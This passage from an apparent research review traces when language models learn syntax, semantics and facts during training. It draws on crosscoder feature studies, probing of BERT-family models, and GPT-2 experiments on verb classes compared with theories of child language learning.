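Previous-token features arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while induction and context-sensitive features appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Previous-token features presumably come first partly because induction depends on information about preceding tokens. None of the three types is specifically grammatical. Context-sensitive features might correspond to topics, which would make them partly semantic, but the rule that identifies them only counts activations.

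The best evidence about syntax comes from sentences like "The teachers near the desk are". Ge and colleagues took 1,000 such sentences and paired each with a version in which singular and plural were swapped. For each feature in Pythia-160M, they multiplied the change in its activation between the two versions by its estimated influence on the choice of verb, then ranked the features by this product. Removing a few dozen of the highest-ranked features was enough to break the model's performance, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to restore it. Randomly chosen features had far less effect.

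The first important features to emerge detected plural nouns, and one of them was specialized for plural subjects. A feature for compound subjects and for phrases placed after a noun, like "near the desk", came next. Two features that mark the end of such a phrase came last, the second more accurate than the first. This order makes sense for the task, because a plural-noun detector is enough for "The teachers are", but in "The teachers near the desk are" the model also has to detect at "desk" that the phrase is over and the verb belongs to "teachers". These features are all syntactic, and they progress from word classes to phrase structure.

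### How much a feature affects the choice of verb

A feature can have a large decoder norm without affecting the task, so Bayazit and colleagues (ACL, July 2026) ranked features by their effect on verb agreement. They trained crosscoders on the middle layers of three models, Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, each with about 1 billion parameters.

Their measure, the indirect effect, starts from a score m for each test sentence:

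m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

The score m is negative when the model prefers the correct verb. A feature's indirect effect is m with the feature switched off minus m with it on. Suppose a model reads "The octopi" and gives "have" a probability of 0.08 and "has" a probability of 0.02. Then m is the natural logarithm of 0.02/0.08, or −1.39. If switching off a plural-noun feature changes both probabilities to 0.05, m becomes 0, and the indirect effect is 1.39. A positive effect means the feature helped the model favor the correct verb. To avoid switching off thousands of features one at a time, the team estimated all the effects together, using gradients computed at ten levels between off and fully active.

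They then compared checkpoints using the relative indirect effect, or RelIE. For a given feature, RelIE at checkpoint c is the size of its effect there as a share of its total effect over all the checkpoints in the crosscoder:

RelIE(c) = |IE(c)| / Σₖ |IE(k)|

In Pythia, for example, the detector for words ending in "-ists" has RelIE values of 0.45 at 1 billion tokens, 0.41 at 4 billion and 0.14 at the end of training. RelIE divides the size of a feature's indirect effect at each checkpoint by the total across the three checkpoints, so the detector had about a third as much influence at the end as at 1 billion tokens. The actual sizes of the effects can't be recovered from these values. RelIE also leaves out the sign of the effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at the next scores the same at both.

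As a check, Bayazit and colleagues switched off the most important features one by one and compared the resulting changes in the model's preferences with RelIE. The average rank correlation was 0.945 for Pythia and 0.952 for OLMo. A similar ratio based on decoder norms, which reflect how strongly a feature exists, matched these changes less closely, with correlations of 0.787 and 0.843. It was weakest for the earliest pair of Pythia checkpoints, 128 million and 1 billion tokens, where its correlation was 0.710, compared with 0.957 for RelIE.

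### From word pieces to noun classes

Bayazit and colleagues hand-labelled the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint. The annotators did not see the RelIE values, so knowing when a feature mattered could not influence its label. Some of the results for Pythia follow.

| What the feature is active on | 1B tokens | 4B tokens | 286B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
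| Words ending in "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "Man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Regular plural nouns | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reaction" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Multi-word names and titles | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The word-piece detectors have most of their influence early, the plural-noun classes peak at 4 billion tokens, and several other grammatical classes come later. A crosscoder trained on only the two earliest checkpoints extends this pattern to earlier in training. At 128 million tokens, two of the influential features respond to the word endings "-ese" and "-ara". Features shared by the 128-million and 1-billion-token checkpoints include detectors for single nouns such as "people", "men" and "analysis".

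This timing is consistent with Ge and colleagues' crosscoders, in which most features start around step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens. Bayazit and colleagues' first two checkpoints in the table, at steps 512 and 2,000, fall on either side of that point, so the switch to noun classes occurs in the interval where Ge and colleagues would predict many new features. The two studies are not fully independent, since Pythia models share their training data. Inaba and colleagues used a different family of models with different training data, and their automatic score rises between 400 million and 4 billion tokens, a range that includes the same point.

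The trend has exceptions both early and late in training. By 1 billion tokens, Pythia already had an influential feature for plural nouns that name artistic professions, with RelIE values of 0.41, 0.39 and 0.20. A crosscoder trained only on the 1-billion and 4-billion-token checkpoints also has a feature for regular plurals naming groups of people, with all of its effect attributed to the earlier checkpoint. This looks inconsistent with the people feature in the table, which has almost no effect before 4 billion tokens. The two may be different features with similar labels, because each crosscoder has its own dictionary, but some kind of noun-class detector clearly had an effect by 1 billion tokens. The late features are more abstract on the whole, but of the nine whose effect is mainly at the end of training, two respond to something as simple as line breaks and one has no clear interpretation.

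The team analyzed only features that affected the choice between singular and plural verbs, which also limits what the results can show about meaning. The labels that sound semantic mostly describe subsets of nouns, such as plural nouns for people or for scientific concepts. A feature for sadness or for chemistry could have formed at any point and been excluded, because neither would help the model choose a verb form. The experiments therefore support the change from word pieces to word classes fairly well, but they do not show when features for abstract meaning form.

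OLMo's longer training shows what happens after agreement accuracy levels off. Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints at 4 billion, 33 billion and about 3 trillion tokens. At 33 billion tokens, they found new, broader features that persisted to the end, including one for the main noun of a noun phrase, whether singular or plural, and one for plural nouns that describe people by their jobs or attributes. However, OLMo's detector for nouns formed from verbs had all of its effect at 4 billion tokens, while Pythia's had most of its effect at the end of training. A later OLMo feature may have taken over the function, but the comparison still suggests that models don't always learn this class late. OLMo also continued to use simple features, and three of the seven features most specific to the final checkpoint respond to line breaks.

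### Features that merge across languages

In the multilingual model BLOOM, the team tracked a second change across four checkpoints, from features for one language to features shared by several. At 550 million tokens, BLOOM had a feature for the French conjunction "et" and another for French nouns related to government and administration. At 6 billion, one feature marked the main verb of a sentence, but only in English. Between 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, a single feature covered the names of people and things in all six languages studied: English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Hindi.

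To measure the merging, Bayazit and colleagues took the ten features that most affected number agreement in each language and counted how many each pair of languages shared. The overlap was moderate at 6 billion tokens and fell slightly at 55 billion among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. By 341 billion tokens it was much higher, especially among those four, although performance on the task had hardly changed since 55 billion. This agrees with Inaba and colleagues' finding that their English-Japanese models learned each language separately before forming bilingual features.

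Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages. Most of Hindi's overlap came from detectors for punctuation and parentheses. The team suggests that the languages' agreement systems partly explain this. A Hindi verb can agree with its subject or its object, depending on whether the action is complete. The features that matter most for Hindi carry more information about objects and verb form than those for English or French.

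Several BLOOM features don't follow the sequence from one language to many. At 550 million tokens, the model already had a feature for plural nouns in English, French and Spanish. At 6 billion, it had one for plural nouns in all six languages, and 83 percent of that feature's total effect occurred at that checkpoint. A feature for relative pronouns, including "that", "who" and the Spanish and Portuguese "que", had nearly equal effects at 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, so it was already multilingual at 6 billion and stayed in use.

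BLOOM does not show a simple order from grammar to meaning either. Between 550 million and 6 billion tokens, less than 2 percent of the way to the last checkpoint, it gained a feature for verbs of liking, loving and appreciating. This feature was active in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and more weakly in Hindi. At 341 billion tokens, a separate feature for the English word "that" still affected agreement, alongside multilingual features that covered the same word.

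## The staged view: probes recover syntax before semantics and facts

The crosscoder studies did not establish when features for abstract meaning form. A researcher using a probe chooses the property in advance and can test for meaning as directly as for grammar. Between 2020 and 2023, several teams probed BERT and related models at different stages of training or after training on different amounts of text. Their results are the main evidence for the last part of the staged view. Performance on grammatical tasks levelled off early, performance on tasks about names and participants' roles improved for longer, and factual knowledge grew slowly. Recent studies of decoder models, the left-to-right kind that includes Pythia and OLMo, do not clearly show the same order.

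### One classifier for each checkpoint

To follow a property through training, a researcher runs the same labelled sentences through each checkpoint, with the model's weights frozen, and trains a new probe on the activations. The probe is usually a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. The researcher then plots the probes' scores on unseen sentences against the training step. Because the labels and the type of classifier stay the same, a rising curve should reflect a change in the activations.

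These are the usual tasks:

| Task | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "near" in "The teachers near the desk smiled" | Preposition |
| Dependencies | "teachers" and "smiled" in the same sentence | Subject and its verb |
| Named entities | "Kent County Club" | Organization |
| Semantic roles | "the window" in "Maria broke the window" and in "The window broke" | The thing that breaks, in both |
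| Factual recall | "Humphrey Cobb was a ___ and novelist" | "screenwriter" |

The window is the object of the first sentence and the subject of the second, so grammatical position alone does not determine its semantic role. Tests of factual recall usually need no classifier because the model fills in the blank itself. To be marked correct, it has to rank the right word above every other word in its vocabulary, which is harder than choosing among a few dozen labels.

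### Linguistic tasks and facts in RoBERTa

RoBERTa is a variant of BERT, a masked language model that predicts hidden tokens from the words on both sides. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a RoBERTa model with 125 million parameters for 1 million steps and saved about 62 checkpoints. The model went through its training text of 46 billion tokens almost three times.

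The team tested linguistic knowledge with linear classifiers and with BLiMP's minimal pairs. The average classifier score reached 97 percent of its best value within 20 percent of training, and the average minimal-pair score did so within 36 percent. Scores on most tests of factual and commonsense knowledge took more than half of training to reach the same mark, and some fluctuated or got worse. One commonsense test asked the model to fill in "shampoo" in "You can use ___ to bathe your dog". The model never learned many of the reasoning tasks, and it stayed at chance when comparing the sizes of two objects.

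This is good evidence that RoBERTa's linguistic scores level off before its factual ones, although the factual tests were also harder to pass. It is little evidence that syntax comes before semantics, because the linguistic tasks included named-entity labelling as well as part of speech and dependencies, and RoBERTa learned them all at similar speeds. In earlier probes of ALBERT, a related model, syntactic and semantic information also both appeared early.

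In *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa on WikiText-103, about 100 million words from Wikipedia, and probed it over the first 200 passes through the text. Probe scores for part of speech, dependencies and phrase types came close to their best after 30 to 60 passes, while those for named entities and semantic roles kept improving. The model saw no new text after the first pass, so the later gains came from further training on the same sentences.

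Voloshina, Serikov and Shavrina (2022), in *Is neural language acquisition similar to natural?*, extended this kind of study to discourse. They probed BERT and a small T5, which has a separate decoder, on 12 tasks, including judging whether a passage was coherent. They also concluded that models acquire linguistic information early in training.

### When a task's directions settle

A probe's score can stop rising while the information it measures is still changing, so *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) examined more than scores. It used five BERT models trained for 2 million steps from different random starting weights. The earliest public checkpoint after initialization was at step 20,000, when scores on many tasks were already close to their final level. The team therefore trained replacement models for the early period and saved 29 more checkpoints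 per model. They trained 2,610 probes across nine tasks.

Their first additional measure is codelength. Suppose two people have the same activations, but only one has the labels. Codelength is the number of bits the first person needs to send the labels to the second, by sending a probe and then whatever the probe gets wrong:

codelength = (bits to correct the probe's predictions) + (bits to describe the probe)

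If the activations group nouns together and verbs together, a simple probe is enough and the codelength is small. If the activations are random, the probe has to memorize individual words, which takes more bits even if it scores well. The team reported codelength as a percentage of its value for the untrained model.

The second measure compares the directions a task's probe uses at one checkpoint with those it uses at the next. The directions at each checkpoint form a subspace, and the team calculated the angles between the two subspaces. An angle of 0° means the probes use the same directions, and 90° means the directions are orthogonal. If the angle stays small, the task's information is in a stable subspace.

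Scores rose most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and the tasks then levelled off at different times:

| Task | When its score levelled off |
|---|---|
| Part of speech, topic of a text | By about step 10,000 |
| Dependencies, coreference (which words refer to the same thing) | Around step 100,000 |
| Named entities | Still rising after step 100,000 |
| Sentiment, whether one sentence follows from another | Early growth, then a small further rise after step 100,000 |

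Although topic is a semantic property, probe performance on it in BERT levelled off as early as on part of speech and well before dependencies. In an earlier study of a recurrent network, Saphra and Lopez found that part of speech was learned before topic. The order in BERT fits a split between single-word and context-dependent properties at least as well as a split between syntax and semantics, since a word like "goalkeeper" can indicate a text's topic by itself.

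The later gains in named entities could also plausibly reflect knowledge of the world rather than meaning. Scores for times and numbers levelled off by about step 10,000, while those for people and organizations kept rising. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues attribute the continued rise to the model's growing knowledge of the world, since there are always more names to learn. Nouns showed the same pattern in the part-of-speech task.

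The directions took much longer to settle than the scores. They turned by about 45° from one checkpoint to the next during the steep phase, and were still turning by 5° to 20° at the end of training. Codelength for part of speech also kept falling after its score had levelled off. The tasks separated into different layers later still, by about step 500,000, with syntax in the middle layers and sentiment higher up. Researchers had seen simpler linguistic tasks in lower layers than complex ones in finished BERT models, and Nikoulina and colleagues suggested that training follows a similar sequence. The late separation suggests that the order of the layers does not reliably show the order of learning.

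### Training time and the amount of text

Two other studies often cited alongside these compare finished models that learned from different amounts of text, rather than following one model through training. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) probed 12 RoBERTa models, three each trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, along with the public RoBERTa, which was trained on about 30 billion. They estimated that 10 million words are enough for 90 percent of the improvement on syntactic tasks. Performance on semantic tasks still improved slightly beyond 100 million words, and performance on the one commonsense task improved substantially only between 1 billion and 30 billion.

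This resembles the staged order, but a corpus-size study measures how much distinct text a model needs for a skill, while a checkpoint study measures when the skill appears in one run. A skill that needs a lot of text has to come late, but one that needs little text can also come late if it takes many updates. In Nikoulina and colleagues' run, syntactic scores took 30 to 60 passes through the corpus to level off, or about 3 billion to 6 billion words in total, although the corpus had ten times as many words as Zhang and colleagues estimated a model needs for most syntactic learning.

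Liu and colleagues repeated their run on 4, 12 and 36 gigabytes of text, and linguistic knowledge came before facts each time. Tripling the Wikipedia text from 4 to 12 gigabytes hardly changed the final scores, but the 36-gigabyte mixture, which added news and stories, improved them.

The estimate of 10 million words also depends on the test of syntax. Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021), in *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, applied a structural probe to the same 12 models. The probe is trained to reconstruct a sentence's whole dependency tree by placing words close together if they are close in the tree. On average, it recovered 56 percent of the links in models trained on 1 million words, 61 percent at 10 million, 69 percent at 100 million and 74 percent at 1 billion. Less than a third of the total gain came by 10 million words. However, on three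 of six groups of syntactic tests, the grammatical predictions of models trained on less text were as good as those of models trained on more, or better.

### Decoder models

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also probed checkpoints of larger public models, but the scores had already levelled off at the earliest ones available. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* uses the more closely spaced early checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and dates each property to the first checkpoint where probe accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reaches 0.70. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only which words each sentence contains.

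| What the probe must tell apart | Example | Emergence step | Accuracy from words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral and neutral words | "betrayed" / "greeted" | 1,000 | 0.86 |
| Positive and negative words | "excellent food" / "terrible food" | 2,000 | 0.80 |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | Lying to "protect" / "humiliate" a brother | 5,000 | 0.63 |
| Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | "handed the finished report" / "handed finished the report" | 6,000 | 0.59 |

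Syntax emerges last here, the reverse of the staged order. But the dates also follow the last column exactly, with the properties easiest to read from single words appearing first. The probe was also poorly suited to syntax because it used the average of the activations across a sentence. The two versions of the report sentence contain the same words, so their averages differ only where word order has affected the activations. Contextual moral meaning is a fairer comparison with syntax than single moral words are. Its emergence step ranged from 4,000 to 7,000 depending on how the team split the sentences into training and test sets, so its 1,000-step gap from syntax is too small to establish an order.

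Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found support for the staged order in Pythia and OLMo 3 without using probes. In Pythia, the probability of correct word forms, such as "books" rather than "book" after "I love", began to rise by about 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 billion and 10 billion. To estimate when semantics emerged, they compared each word's embedding with its embedding at the final checkpoint. The similarity began to rise only after 1 billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion. However, an embedding can carry meaning before it reaches its final direction. In BERT, the directions encoding part of speech kept changing long after probes could detect it, so syntax would also appear to emerge late by this measure.

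Distance-based measures can make syntax appear to emerge late. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) measures how far apart Pythia-410M places different sentence structures, such as the passive. The separation rises sharply only around step 64,000, or about 134 billion tokens, whereas the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model has mostly learned basic agreement by 4 billion tokens. The two results involve different constructions, and the distance between two structures can keep growing after a classifier can already tell them apart.

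Probes can also read some semantic information very early in training. He et al. trained probes on the rows of Pythia's readout matrix, which has one row per token, to recognize broad categories from the dictionary WordNet, such as nouns for animals. The categories became readable between 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the way through training, when Pythia also learns much of basic agreement. These are categories of single words, so the result does not show when the model learns meanings that depend on context. The decoder studies do not confirm that syntax comes before semantics, but none repeats the BERT-era tasks closely enough to refute it.

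### What the probe learns by itself

A probe can also score high by memorizing the answers. Even random embeddings identify each word, so a probe can learn that the vector for "desk" goes with the label "noun". Probes for part of speech and coreference already scored above 60 percent on Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' untrained models.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect by giving probes a second, meaningless task. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept it the same in every sentence. "Desk" might always count as a verb and "teachers" as a comma. The labels follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can only memorize them. The difference between the two scores is called selectivity:

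selectivity = (accuracy on the real task) − (accuracy on the control task)

On one layer of ELMo, a recurrent model, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real tags and 71.2 percent on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5, so its high score on real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Liu and colleagues similarly chose linear classifiers because, in a pilot study, more complex ones did very well even on an untrained RoBERTa.

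Two sets of activations can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. ELMo's first layer scored slightly higher than its second on part of speech, 97.2 percent against 96.6, but the second layer had higher selectivity, at 31.4. The same could happen between an early and a late checkpoint if word identity becomes harder to read from the activations as the model adds context. Accuracy could then stay flat even though the grammatical information had improved.

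Control tasks also have limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74 percent on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones, although other tests in the paper suggested that the probe learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain information that helps with random labels. Activations do contain the identity of each word, which is all the control task requires.

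### Information the model does not use

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. Later layers may not use it, or the readout may not yet turn it into the right prediction, as with "The keys to the cabinet" in Pythia-1B. To test how much the readout contributes to such delays, He and colleagues trained three 31-million-parameter models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. With a faster readout, the models' predictions caught up with their activations sooner, and the final loss hardly changed.

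A gap between what a probe can decode from a model's activations and what the model predicts can also persist late in training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) examines six-choice questions that Pythia-1.4B answered wrongly. In some cases, a probe identified the right answer but the model gave it a probability below one in six. The number of such cases grew from 64 to 147 over training.

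Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether probe scores predict grammatical behavior across 32 finished models. They compared how well three kinds of probe recovered dependency trees with how often each model preferred the correct sentence in BLiMP, and found no significant relationship for any probe over BLiMP as a whole. For difficult agreement and question-like sentences, they also checked whether the probe had found the one link that mattered, such as the link from subject to verb. The probe's success or failure matched the model's only 40 to 60 percent of the time. Because the study compared finished models, probe scores and behavior could still improve together within one training run.

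Testing whether a model uses the information requires an intervention. In one described by Nikoulina and colleagues, Elazar and colleagues removed linguistic information from a fully trained BERT so that linear probes could no longer read it. The model became worse at predicting hidden words when it lost information about parts of speech, dependencies or named entities, but it did not need information about where phrases begin and end. A clear rise in a phrase-boundary probe's performance during training therefore may not show when the model learned anything it relies on to predict words.

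## A rival view: word classes are learned before individual words

Jian and Manning tracked the predictions of GPT-2 small through training, rather than probing its activations, to see how it learns verbs. In one comparison, the model separated two classes of verbs slightly before it separated the verbs within each class, but the lead was only as long as the gap between two checkpoints. In another, it did both at once. Jian and Manning take this as evidence for the class-first view. That view and the staged view mostly concern different things, although they look like opposites.

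### Two accounts of how children learn verbs

Jian and Manning take their question from research on children. English speakers know facts about individual verbs and about whole classes of verbs, and psychologists disagree about which children learn first.

According to the exemplar-first account, children start by storing examples of the language they hear. In Michael Tomasello's version, as Houghton and Kapatsinski summarize it, children's early constructions are tied to particular words and become general only gradually. Fisher, Gertner and colleagues (2010), in *Syntactic bootstrapping*, illustrate this kind of account with "kiss". A child could learn that the noun before "kiss" names the person kissing and the noun after it names the person kissed, and still not know how to interpret the nouns around any other verb. As evidence, researchers point out that young children often use a verb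 only with the nouns and sentence structures they have heard it with. Ambridge (2019), in *Against stored abstractions*, goes further, arguing that speakers don't need stored categories and instead handle a new form by comparing it on the spot with many stored examples.

Steven Pinker, Lila Gleitman and Cynthia Fisher defend versions of the abstraction-first account, in which children are predisposed to record what they hear in general terms. From sentences with "kiss", a child would learn that the noun before a verb names the one who acts, and could apply this to new verbs immediately. Fisher and colleagues describe a test in which 21-month-olds watched two videos side by side, one of a girl acting on a boy and the other of the boy acting on the girl. When the children heard a sentence with an invented verb, "The girl is kradding the boy!", they looked longer at the video in which the girl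 was acting. Mistakes such as "you can't happy me" also support this account, because children are unlikely to have copied them from adults.

On both accounts, children learn facts about individual words. *The role of abstract syntactic knowledge in language acquisition* (2002), a reply to Tomasello, accepts the evidence for this but argues that children also use more general knowledge early on.

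The accounts predict different training curves. If a model learns exemplars first, "give" and "sell" should start to differ from each other before the model consistently distinguishes verbs of giving from verbs of motion. If it learns abstractions first, "give" and "sell" should together move away from "go" and only later separate from each other. According to Jian and Manning, Ambridge has suggested that language models are compatible with the exemplar account because they have enough parameters to memorize their training text.

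### Comparing verbs by the words a model expects next

Jian and Manning used 450 checkpoints from the Stanford runs of GPT-2 small, covering all of training. They collected Wikipedia sentences containing verbs from four classes and cut each sentence off just after a preposition and "the". The next word should name a recipient after "She gave the prize to the", for example, and a destination after "She walked to the".

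| Verb class | Examples | Verbs | Sentences | What the missing word names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To-dative | give, sell | 35 | 1,841 | A recipient |
| Motion | go, walk | 36 | 1,942 | A destination |
| Reciprocal | speak, meet | 16 | 465 | The other participant |
| Spray-load | spray, load | 16 | 404 | A substance |

They compared to-dative verbs with motion verbs, which both take "to" here, and reciprocal verbs with spray-load verbs, which both take "with". Because the classes in each pair share a preposition, the preposition can't explain a difference between them. For each verb, they averaged the model's next-token probabilities over all of that verb's sentences. "Go" had 130 sentences, but "refund" had only five.

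They then measured how far apart the averages for two verbs were, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, the divergence is

D_JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

where H is the entropy. This equals the average of the KL divergences of P and Q from M. It is zero when P and Q are identical and reaches its maximum of 1 bit (0.693 nats) when they have no tokens in common. Unlike the KL divergence, it is the same whichever distribution comes first.

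Suppose only four words could come next, with these probabilities:

| Next word | After "give … to the" | After "sell … to the" | After "go to the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| public | ½ | ¼ | ⅛ |
| family | ¼ | ½ | ⅛ |
| airport | ⅛ | ⅛ | ½ |
| scene | ⅛ | ⅛ | ¼ |

The distributions for "give" and "go" each have an entropy of 1.75 bits. Their average assigns probability 5/16 to each of "public" and "airport" and 3/16 to each of "family" and "scene", so its entropy is about 1.95 bits. The divergence between "give" and "go" is therefore about 0.20 bits. The same calculation for "give" and "sell" yields only 0.06 bits, because recipients are more likely after both verbs.

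The **item measure** is the average divergence between a verb and the other verbs in its class. When it rises, the model has started to treat members of the class differently from one another.

The **class measure** is the percentage of verbs that are reliably closer to their own class than to the other one. Jian and Manning used a Mann–Whitney U-test to decide whether each verb qualifies. The test ranks all of the verb's divergences by size and checks whether those from the other class rank higher than chance would explain (p < 0.001).

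At the start of training, verbs should be nearly indistinguishable on both measures. Houghton and Kapatsinski checked this at the first checkpoint of a different 125-million-parameter transformer. The average divergence was 0.0074 nats both among verbs of the same class and between to-dative and motion verbs. A later rise means that the model distinguishes the verbs, but its predictions for them may still be wrong.

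### A lead of one checkpoint

For to-dative and motion verbs, differences between classes appeared 50 steps before differences within each class. For reciprocal and spray-load verbs, both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. By step 300, to-dative and motion verbs formed two clear groups. The divergence between these groups peaked around step 3,000, while verbs within each group continued to move apart until the end of training. A few verbs never became reliably closer to their own class.

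According to Stanford CRFM, the developers saved a checkpoint every 50 steps between steps 100 and 2,000. The lead is therefore one checkpoint, the smallest that could be visible at this stage, and the real lead could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 100 steps. A more informative result is that individual verbs did not separate before the classes in either comparison, although the exemplar-first account predicts that they should.

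Jian and Manning also followed four words through training: "public" and "family", which typically follow to-dative verbs, and "airport" and "scene", which typically follow motion verbs. They compared how each word's probability changed after different verbs. The curves for "airport" and "scene" stayed highly correlated for longer among motion verbs than among to-dative verbs, and the reverse was true for "public" and "family". The correlations never increased much over training. If the model had learned each verb separately and generalized later, the curves would presumably have become more alike as the class formed.

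### A learner that only counts

The order might come from the text rather than from the way GPT-2 learns. To check, Jian and Manning built a baseline that only counts words. For each verb in the right construction, it counts nearby words in GPT-2's training data, leaving out very common ones such as "the". They add more text to represent further training.

The baseline showed the opposite pattern. With little text, to-dative verbs moved apart because each had occurred near a few words by chance. As the counts grew and overlapped more, these verbs became similar again, and the class stood out from motion verbs only then. Jian and Manning take this contrast as evidence that GPT-2 has a bias towards abstraction.

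Houghton and Kapatsinski showed that this comparison depends heavily on one setting. Before turning counts into probabilities, the baseline adds a small number k to every count:

probability of a word = (its count + k) / (total count + k × vocabulary size)

Suppose a verb has occurred once, followed by "airport". With k = 0.1, "airport" becomes 11 times as likely as any other word to follow that verb. With k = 1, it becomes only twice as likely. The smaller k is, the more a single accidental observation changes the learner's predictions.

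Houghton and Kapatsinski simulated learners of this kind with two classes of verbs, one of 35 and one of 36. The learners based each verb's distribution only on observations of that verb, so they could not generalize from one verb to another. The results depended on k.

| k | Class differences first | Item differences first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 41% |
| 1 | 70% | 17% |

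In the remaining runs, both appeared together or at least one did not appear. Jian and Manning's baseline used k = 0.5, but the right comparison is unclear because the simulated vocabulary had 1,000 tokens and GPT-2's has about 50,000.

A pure memorizer can appear to learn classes first because the class measure depends only on how the divergences rank, so it can detect a tiny difference if that difference is consistent. The item measure, however, has to reach a fixed size, which Houghton and Kapatsinski set at 0.01. If every divergence in the example with "give", "sell" and "go" were a hundred times smaller, "give" would still be closer to "sell" than to "go", but the difference between "give" and "sell" would be too small to count.

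This removes most of the 50-step lead's support for the abstraction-first account. It does not show that GPT-2 memorizes, and the simulations did not cover the probability curves for words such as "airport". The count-based baseline also does not represent every exemplar theory. In Ambridge's theory, speakers draw analogies between stored examples, so what they have heard with "sell" can influence what they expect after "give". The baseline keeps each verb's counts separate, so its failure to match GPT-2 is evidence against isolated memorization, but not against storage combined with analogy.

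### Transitivity, verb classes and relative clauses

In a second experiment, Jian and Manning examined two more constructions in the same models. The first is transitivity, or whether a verb needs an object. "The truck hadn't fallen" is a complete sentence, but "The truck hadn't astounded" needs an object. They used 1,000 such pairs from BLiMP.

The other construction is the relative clause. In "The person that they sold the land to", the person is already the recipient, so no other recipient should follow. In "The person thinks that they sold the land to", the recipient is still missing. A model that has learned the construction should predict different continuations for these two beginnings, although they end in the same words. The team built 824 such pairs with to-dative verbs and 288 with reciprocal verbs.

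For both constructions, differences between individual pairs appeared at the same time as reliable differences between the categories. The relative-clause pairs also produced a false category difference at the start of training because one member of every pair contained "thinks". Using a variety of verbs, such as "believes" and "knows", reduced the effect. The class measure can evidently respond to a single word, so an early rise doesn't always mean the model has learned a grammatical category.

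The constructions emerged in the same order in three runs with different seeds.

| Distinction | Type | When it emerged | Position of the word the prediction depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive and intransitive verbs | Syntactic | Before step 100 | Immediately before the prediction |
| To-dative and motion verbs, reciprocal and spray-load verbs | Semantic | After step 100 | At least three words back |
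| Relative clauses and ordinary clauses | Syntactic | After about step 1,000 | At least five words back |

The semantic distinction therefore emerged after one syntactic distinction and before another. The verb classes also differ in sentence structure, but this test measured whether the model predicted recipients or destinations in the same position, which depends mainly on meaning.

The last column suggests a simpler description of the sequence, in which the model learns short word sequences before longer ones, as in the staged view. A model that has learned only bigrams could distinguish "astounded" from "fallen", because many more objects follow one than the other. It could not distinguish "gave the prize to the" from "walked to the", since both end in the same two words. Jian and Manning's experiment does not separate this explanation from others, and they note that the frequency of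 each construction could also produce the order. Evanson and colleagues found a similar order in 2023, but the abilities they tested developed gradually and in parallel.

The model learned relative clauses earlier for some verb classes than for others. The median verb showed a clear difference by step 950 in the reciprocal class but only by step 1,900 in the to-dative class. Jian and Manning conclude that the model learns the construction separately for each class, which is a narrower abstraction than a general rule for relative clauses. Sentence length may also contribute to the gap, because the to-dative sentences contain an extra object, such as "the land", which puts the decisive words further from the prediction.

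The early appearance of transitivity fits Gleitman's proposal that children use the structures around a verb to work out its meaning, a process called syntactic bootstrapping. Hearing "see" before a clause, as in "Let's see if Granny's home!", is a clue that the verb can describe a mental state. Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2026) tested whether language models benefit from such clues in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings Revisited*. They trained models on about 10 million tokens of speech to children, either shuffling the word order or replacing the content words that occurred with each verb. Shuffling impaired verb learning more than replacing the content words did. Models evidently use syntax to learn verb meanings, but this doesn't establish that they have to learn transitivity before verb classes.

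### Which parts conflict with the staged view

The crosscoder studies behind the staged view examine what each internal feature detects, while Jian and Manning examine how widely a new pattern applies when it first affects predictions. A model could have separate token features for "give" and "sell", since even random embeddings distinguish them, and still predict the same words after both. Token features would then appear before class features inside the model, but its predictions would reflect the verbs' shared class before they reflected differences between the individual verbs.

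The early statistical stages are also compatible with Jian and Manning's results. A model that predicts only from token frequencies makes the same prediction after every verb, so it can't have learned anything specific to "give". As the model learns longer sequences, its predictions after "give … to the" and "sell … to the" would probably diverge early if it learned them as unrelated facts, but they could change together if one adjustment to the weights affected both.

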